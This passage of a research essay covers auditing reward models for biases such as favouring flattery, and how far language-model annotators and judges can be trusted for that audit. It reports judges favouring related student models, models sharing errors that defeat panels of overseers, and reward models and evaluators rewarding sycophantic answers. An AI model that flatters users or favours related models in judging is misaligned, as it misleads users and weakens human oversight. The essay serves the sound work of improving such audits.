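| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% | 54% / 46% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% | 51% / 49% |

The bias barely weakened when an extra model came between the judge and the student, so an auditor can't dismiss a connection just because it is indirect. Belonging to the same model family mattered much less. The effect for different series may also have been small because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are weaker judges, were less consistent overall.

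The form of the training data also made a large difference. The score was 23.6% when the students learned from a model's text. It was 5.2% in another test, where the students learned first from human-written answers and then from a model's choices between two responses. Skywork-V2-8B learned from choices, which suggests a weaker effect. The comparison is loose, though, because a reward model learns to reproduce the choices themselves, whereas Li and colleagues looked for traces of them in the text a student wrote.

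Style seems to account for much of the effect. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. Removing style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini pair, which started at 18.8%, either change reduced the score to about 14.5%. Audits of reward models often investigate style and formatting too, and a judge that favours a related model's tone or use of lists is poorly suited to deciding whether a reward model favours them too much.

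For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the preference leakage score was close to zero with both students (−0.1% and 1.7%). Perhaps neither judge favoured its own student, but the score would also be zero if the two judges had the same preferences, since both would then favour the same student. The score can therefore detect only preferences that differ between the judges. It misses those they share, which are also the most likely to survive when a developer merges labels from several models.

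### Whether a model from another company is independent

Choosing an annotator from an unrelated family helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models, the two had chosen the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

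Shared ancestry explained part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and another 7.6 points higher when they had the same architecture. It rose by about 5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, where many models are proprietary and architectures couldn't be compared, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added about 13.5. Two accurate models from different companies may therefore have more errors in common than two less accurate models from the same company.

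Models can also share a lineage that isn't publicly known. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a version of Cohen's kappa that compares two models' errors and corrects for accuracy.

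For yes-or-no answers, the observed agreement is the share of cases in which the models are both right or both wrong, and the chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two annotators that are each right on 90% of responses would, with independent errors, both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so the chance agreement is 82%. If the observed agreement is 91%, the measure is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of responses. The second annotator repeats 55% of the first one's errors, compared with the 10% expected if their errors were independent.

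Goel and colleagues extended the measure to use the probabilities models give to each answer, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They also had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

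Most of this evidence concerns factual questions. A judge that makes the same factual error as the writer of an answer will mark the answer correct, but such errors don't affect whether a response contains a list. Kim and colleagues also tested a task that relies more on judgement, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job advertisements. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had an average correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Rating flattery is probably more like this task than like detecting lists.

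### Recognising a feature and liking it

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if it is capable and aligned enough. This is very plausible for most of the biases they found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the version with triple spaces in 2% of pairs and the version with made-up details in about 16%, and a modest change in the judge's preferences would not bring either figure to 50%. It also chose Grok's rewrites praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, which is close to flattery, only 9% of the time. The high sycophancy rates in the earlier test came from older models and milder flattery, so they shouldn't be applied to newer judges without a new test.

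The choice of judge mattered more in borderline cases. Three features reliably raised the reward, but the judge's verdict wasn't clear enough to count them as biases, and another judge might have decided differently. The choice might also matter little because capable models have similar preferences. Replacing one judge with another would then change few verdicts, including the wrong ones, and agreement among judges would look like confirmation even when they all made the same mistake.

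The case for trusting a related model is stronger for presence labels, because a model can recognise a feature even when it prefers responses that have it. In Cao and colleagues' test, models that preferred different responses still usually agreed on which one was more sycophantic. If preferring a response made a model overlook its sycophancy, the models should have agreed less often when their preferences differed.

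GPT-4o, for example, was one of the evaluators that favoured sycophantic answers, yet its labels for emotional validation usually matched the human majority in the check by Cheng and colleagues. It did much worse in the check by Klem and Peters, but mainly because it flagged responses that lacked the behaviour, whereas a blind spot would have made it miss responses that had it.

A judge also doesn't need to recognise a text's source to favour it. The judges tested by Li and colleagues favoured their own student models' style, but most did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students' text. The students' answers were distinguishable, since a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. An auditor therefore can't rule out a shared bias by asking a judge whether it recognises a text.

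These papers don't establish how lineage affects presence labels. Some of the labels that two models agree on could be mistakes that both make, and the studies of GPT-4o didn't record how any reward model scored the mislabelled responses. A direct test would vary the annotator's lineage while keeping the reward model fixed, and none of these papers does that.

Christian and colleagues have released models that would suit such a test, since they trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preferences. A Llama annotator and a Gemma annotator could label the same responses, with careful human labels as the reference. For each combination of annotator and reward model, let D be the average reward of the flattering responses that the annotator missed minus that of the ones it caught, in standard deviations of that reward model's scores. The effect of shared weights would be

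½[D(Llama, Llama) + D(Gemma, Gemma) − D(Llama, Gemma) − D(Gemma, Llama)]

with the annotator named first. The subtraction removes any tendency of one annotator to miss high-scoring flattery whichever reward model is under audit. A clearly positive result would mean that annotators are especially prone to miss the flattery that a related reward model likes. To test the effect of shared labels, researchers would need two reward models with the same base and the same responses, one trained on people's choices and the other on the choices of the model that later serves as the annotator.

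## Checking and correcting the annotator with independent evidence

A check is more informative when it is unlikely to repeat the annotator's mistakes. Code and artificially planted biases depend least on language models, followed by careful human labels. Panels of other language models are cheaper, but they often share the annotator's errors.

### Code and planted biases

When code can detect a feature, an auditor can compare the annotator's label with the code's on every response with almost no effort. The auditor still has to read the disagreements, because either label may be wrong. This method gives good estimates of the annotator's sensitivity and specificity for lists, but little evidence about how well it labels flattery.

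A word search can partially check an annotator's flattery labels. Nearly every response that opens with "Great question!" contains praise, so an annotator that misses many of these isn't usable, but one that catches them all may still miss subtler praise.

To test their search, Wang and colleagues planted biases using one reward model as both the model under audit and the preference judge. For responses with the chosen feature, they added a fixed bonus to the audited model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. A language model that read the scored responses often proposed the planted feature, unless the feature was very rare or nearly universal. Each condition had only ten trials, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

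This experiment tests hypothesis generation but not the annotator, because regular expressions, rather than a language model, determined which responses had the feature. A search method could pass this test perfectly and still mislabel which responses have each feature it later proposes.

An auditor can test the annotator by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward of every response that code identifies as containing a list. With the code's labels, the group difference rises by exactly 0.5. With the annotator's labels, it rises by 0.5 × (PPV + NPV − 1), so dividing the rise by 0.5 gives the shrinkage factor. If 30% of responses had lists, an annotator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 would recover 0.47 of the 0.5. The auditor can also use the original rewards to check for errors that depend on reward. If the group difference before the bonus is 0.2 with the code's labels and 0.4 with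 the annotator's, shrinkage can't explain the larger difference.

### Human gold labels

For features such as flattery, gold labels have to come from people. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise researchers to keep these labels out of the prompt and any tuning, and to decide beforehand how much agreement they need. That level should depend on how the model's labels will be used. For example, if a feature has a prevalence of 5% and sensitivity is 0.90, specificity must be about 0.99 for the group difference to keep at least 80% of its true size.

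The people who label should not see the reward, the annotator's answer, or which response anyone preferred. If they are checking rewrites, they also should not know which version the rewriter was told to make flattering. Fang and colleagues list a faster option, in which a different language model drafts the gold labels and people verify them. However, people may accept the draft in doubtful cases, where an independent opinion matters most.

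The choice of human annotators also matters. In their work on the SILICON workflow, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among experts than among crowd workers. They also warn that researchers who label their own data may unconsciously favour their hypotheses, and they recommend using independent assistants. The same risk applies to an auditor who already suspects that a reward model favours flattery.

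Random sampling wastes much of this effort when a feature is rare. If 5% of responses contain flattery, a random sample of 200 will include about ten that do. If the annotator detects nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%.

Sampling by predicted label finds many more examples. Suppose the flattery annotator from earlier (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) labels 10,000 responses, giving 925 "yes" labels and 9,075 "no" labels. If people check 200 from each group, they should find about 97 flattering responses in the "yes" sample, enough to estimate PPV well. They should find only about one in the "no" sample. One miss in 200 is compatible with about 1 to 250 misses among all 9,075, and so with a sensitivity from 64% to nearly 100%.

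To find more misses, the auditor can oversample responses that the annotator labeled "no" but a word search or a second model flags. This sample no longer resembles the full set, so the auditor must record each response's probability of selection and use it to weight the overall figures.

### Whether the annotator could replace a person

Gold labels show how often an annotator is right, but not whether that accuracy is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with individual people. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others on each item.

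Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if a statistical test shows that

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the money and time that a model saves. The suggested values are 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for testing several people, the model passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt.

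The basic test has a serious, acknowledged weakness when features are rare. If a program that always answers "no" is compared with three perfect annotators on 100 responses, five of which contain flattery, it ties on 95 and loses on five, so ρ_f is 0.95 and ρ_h is 1. The difference of 0.05 is within even the strictest suggested allowance, so the program passes. Something similar happened with a real set of news summaries, 89% of which experts had given the top score for consistency. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed, while the other models had a much lower ρ_f.

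Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. The two labels then count equally, so the program's ρ_f falls to 0.5 and the program fails. But the five flattering responses carry half the weight, so the 100 responses provide only as much information as about 19 equally weighted ones. Sampling more flattering responses avoids most of this loss.

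The original test also requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether disagreement among the three rises by more than a small margin, set at 10% by default. Because the test measures agreement beyond chance, the program that always answers "no" would fail. Replacing one of three perfect annotators with it would reduce agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

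Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47%. About 100 items were often enough. One image dataset had known correct answers against which to check the verdicts. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

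The test works only if the human annotators agree with each other to some extent. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. People agreed only weakly about flattery in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which suggests that some flattery labels would be close to that minimum.

A model that passes either test labels about as well as a typical person, but its errors may still be related to reward, which matters more for the estimated bias.

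### Correcting the estimates

Human labels can also correct an estimate made with the annotator's labels. The simplest correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, recovers the true prevalence from the observed share of "yes" labels:

prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The flattery annotator labels 9.25% of responses "yes". The formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%, which is the correct rate.

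Small errors in the assumed specificity change the estimate a lot. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 0.94, the estimate would fall to 3.9%. At 0.96 it would rise to 6.1%, and at 0.90 it would be negative. The formula also assumes that the annotator is as accurate on the new responses as on the ones people used to measure its accuracy. That assumption failed in the earlier example of rewrites full of friendly remarks.

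Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the model's average label without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the same responses. The auditor takes the average model label over all responses and adds the sample's average difference, human label minus model label. If the model labels 9.25% of all responses as flattery, and the human rate in the sample is 4.25 percentage points lower than the model's, the estimate is 5%.

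The estimated prevalence is right on average however poor the model is, but a poor model makes it noisy. The table shows its standard error when people label 400 of the 10,000 responses.

| How the auditor uses 400 human labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 1.1 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 1.2 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | 0.85 |
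| 200 from each predicted label, weighted | 0.6 |

With the basic method, adding 10,000 model labels makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. The annotator's false positives are almost as common as flattery, so the difference between human and model labels varies more than the human labels do. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight. The best weight in this example is 0.48, the same as the shrinkage factor for the reward gap. This version needs about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. Choosing which responses people label helps even more.

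Such reductions in human labeling may have a general limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The proof concerns evaluations of models, so it doesn't necessarily apply to presence labels.

Neither prevalence formula corrects the group difference in reward. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, can do this because it corrects each label before the auditor calculates anything. For a response that a person has labelled, the corrected label is

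model label + (human label − model label) / probability of selection

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Other responses keep the model's label. The auditor then uses the corrected labels as weights. The average reward of flattering responses is the sum of corrected label × reward, divided by the sum of the corrected labels. For plain responses, the weight is 1 minus the corrected label.

Individual corrected labels can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. If people check 200 of the 925 "yes" responses, each response has a 0.216 probability of selection, and each false positive they find gets a corrected label of 1 − 1/0.216, or about −3.6. These negative labels offset the false positives that they didn't check. A missed case among the 200 checked "no" responses gets a label of about 45, because it also represents misses among the unchecked responses in that group of 9,075.

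The method removes reward-dependent error without assuming anything about the annotator's accuracy. For the earlier annotator that mistook warmth for flattery, the corrected gap would be close to zero on average instead of 0.28. However, the method assumes that the auditor selects responses at random with known probabilities, that every response has some chance of selection, and that the human labels are correct. If the labellers skip difficult responses, the correction is no longer valid.

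Correcting the gap makes its confidence interval much wider. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the uncorrected gap from 10,000 responses has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14, but the interval is centered on the wrong value. Correcting it with 400 human labels fixes this but widens the margin to about ±0.55. With 1,600 human labels, half from each predicted label, the margin would still be ±0.27. A corrected estimate of a rare feature's group difference may therefore be too imprecise to use, which is another reason to prefer counterfactual pairs.

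### Panels of language models

When human labels are too expensive, auditors often have several models label the same data and check whether the labels agree. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for traits that distinguish one language model's writing from another's, such as formality or humour, and uses agreement to filter them. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B each decide which of two responses shows more of a trait. Each model judges the pair twice, once in each order, and counts as undecided if its answer depends on the order. The system drops traits on which the two models' labels have a kappa below 0.2.

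This is a sensible way to remove vague descriptions, although 0.2 is a low threshold. In a comparison of chatbots, kappa was 0.64 for bold or italic text and 0.62 for humour. It was 0.41 for acknowledging limits or uncertainty, the trait closest to hedging, and lowest, at 0.32, for personal pronouns, which a program could count. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that the inexpensive models they used as judges were often wrong.

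Low agreement between two models shows that at least one is wrong, or that the description is unclear. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may be making the same mistakes. The flattery annotator wrongly flags 47.5 of every 1,000 responses and correctly flags 45, so 49% of its "yes" labels are right. Suppose a second annotator is equally accurate and makes independent errors. It would repeat about 2.4 of the false positives and confirm 40.5 of the correct labels. Of the responses both annotators flagged, 94% would be correctly labeled. If the second annotator instead repeated 80% of the first one's false positives and confirmed 95% of its correct labels, that figure would be only 53%.

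Kohli measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority vote of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

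On three datasets, the panel's majority vote was at best 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge, and at worst 6.5 points less accurate. Giving more weight to better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that juries of three or four models never clearly beat the best single model on seven sets of graded texts. But an auditor can't just use the best judge instead, because identifying it requires gold labels.

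Choosing models from different families helps only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, in tests, ten preference judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were sometimes more alike within a family, but changing the family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. Most of this evidence concerns preferences or difficult judgements, so panels may do better when asked only whether a feature is present. But Pombal and colleagues found that even judges applying simple written rules shared some mistakes.

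A panel of models is still useful for choosing which items people should review. Items on which the models disagree are good candidates, but people should also check a random sample of the unanimous ones.

### Rewriting twice

Counterfactual pairs need a different check, because the rewriter may change more than the feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by rewriting each response twice. If the feature is flattery, the rewriter adds it to a plain response and then removes it from the result. When a response already contains flattery, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back. The auditor measures the effect of flattery by comparing the two rewrites and ignores the original.

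Rewriting the text twice is meant to make unintended changes appear in both of the versions being compared. In one example, a film review full of typos starts with a vowel, and the reward model gives it −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrites the review to start with a consonant, it also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrites the review again to start with a vowel, and the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives a difference of zero.

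Reber and colleagues repeated this on many reviews, adding typos only to those that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the group difference and the single rewrite both showed a growing false penalty for starting with a vowel, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero.

Double rewriting would also help when the original already has the feature, as some originals did in Wang and colleagues' audit, because each pair would include a version from which the rewriter has removed the feature. If the annotator mislabels whether the original has the feature, the error then does little harm, since it changes only the order of the two edits.

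The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes are equally likely whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on whether the feature is present. Correcting typos satisfies the first assumption if the rewriter does it every time. Changes in length often violate it, because adding flattery usually makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter.

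Double rewriting can't correct a rewriter's wrong definition of a feature. If the rewriter treats any friendly remark as flattery, it will add a friendly remark and then remove it, so the measured effect will still be that of friendliness. Reber and colleagues judged the quality of their rewrites by reading examples, and they say such judgments are ultimately subjective.

### Whether people are an independent standard

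Most of these checks depend on human judgment, and reward models learn from people's choices. If people prefer flattering answers, a reward model can learn that preference, and people asked to judge by preference will then approve of it. Dunlap and colleagues found that users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to choose responses with bold or italic text, more humour and fewer ethical comments. A reward model that had learned these tastes would look unbiased to the same users.

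This circularity mainly affects preference. A person can enjoy praise and still recognise it, so human presence labels are more independent of the reward than human preferences are. They aren't completely independent, because people, like language models, may overlook flattery in an answer they like. Omar and colleagues point out that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test that relies on human labels. In their SILICON work, Cheng and colleagues similarly distinguish agreement with the human reference from agreement with the truth. Revising a prompt can bring the model's labels closer to people's without making them more accurate.

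An auditor can reduce the overlap by having different people label whether a feature is present and which response they prefer, and by asking both groups not to consult language models. The annotators of Skywork's preference data could consult them. Some questions have answers that don't depend on human taste. If a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, the auditor can check whether the response endorses it, without asking anyone which response they prefer.

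### A worked protocol for one flattery hypothesis

Suppose a search produces the hypothesis that a reward model favours responses that praise the user. The invented numbers below illustrate how the checks work together.

1. The auditor defines the feature as praise of the user or of the user's question or idea, whether or not the praise is deserved. The definition excludes thanks, greetings and sympathy. "What a thoughtful question!" counts, and "Thanks for asking, happy to help!" doesn't. The auditor fixes the definition, the prompts, the model versions and the statistical tests before looking at any rewards, since the study of "LLM hacking" by Baumann and colleagues found that almost any conclusion is available to someone who chooses these afterwards.

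2. Two rewriters from different companies each edit responses to 300 new requests, first adding praise and then removing it. They also make a control version that adds a friendly greeting without praise. If greetings raise the reward as much as praise does, the bias is towards friendliness.

3. Three people label both versions of 100 praise pairs from each rewriter, without knowing which version is which. They find praise in 92% of the first rewriter's "with" versions and 2% of its "without" versions. For the second rewriter, the figures are 55% and 1%, because it often added only a greeting. The auditor doesn't divide the second rewriter's gain by 0.54, since greetings may affect the reward too. Instead, the auditor clarifies the instruction and repeats the step for that rewriter with new requests.

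4. The auditor compares the rewards. With the first rewriter, praise raises the reward by 0.50 and a greeting raises it by 0.15. The difference is 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.52. The second rewriter must show a similar difference after the repeat, or the auditor reports that the effect depends on the rewriter.

5. Three other people compare the two versions of 150 pairs in which the first group confirmed the difference. The majority chooses the version with praise in 38% of pairs (95% confidence interval 30% to 46%), so the feature counts as a bias. If the figure had been close to 50%, the auditor would have reported that the reward model rewards praise and that people are indifferent to it.

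6. To find out how common praise is in ordinary responses, the annotator labels 10,000 of them and flags 925. People check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, without seeing the labels or the rewards. They confirm praise in 97 of the flagged responses and find it in one of the others, which gives a prevalence of 4.9%.

7. The same labels show whether the annotator's errors depend on the reward. The 103 wrongly flagged responses score 0.6 higher on average than the 199 correctly unflagged ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. The uncorrected group difference is 0.37, with a margin of ±0.14, but the corrected one is 0.1 ± 0.55. The auditor reports the corrected figure as inconclusive and relies on the counterfactual pairs.

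With three people judging each item, this takes 3,450 human judgements, including the repeat for the second rewriter. Doing the same for all 17 features from Wang and colleagues' search would take nearly 60,000. The order of the steps reduces the number of judgements, because the auditor needs the last two steps only for features that pass the paired test.
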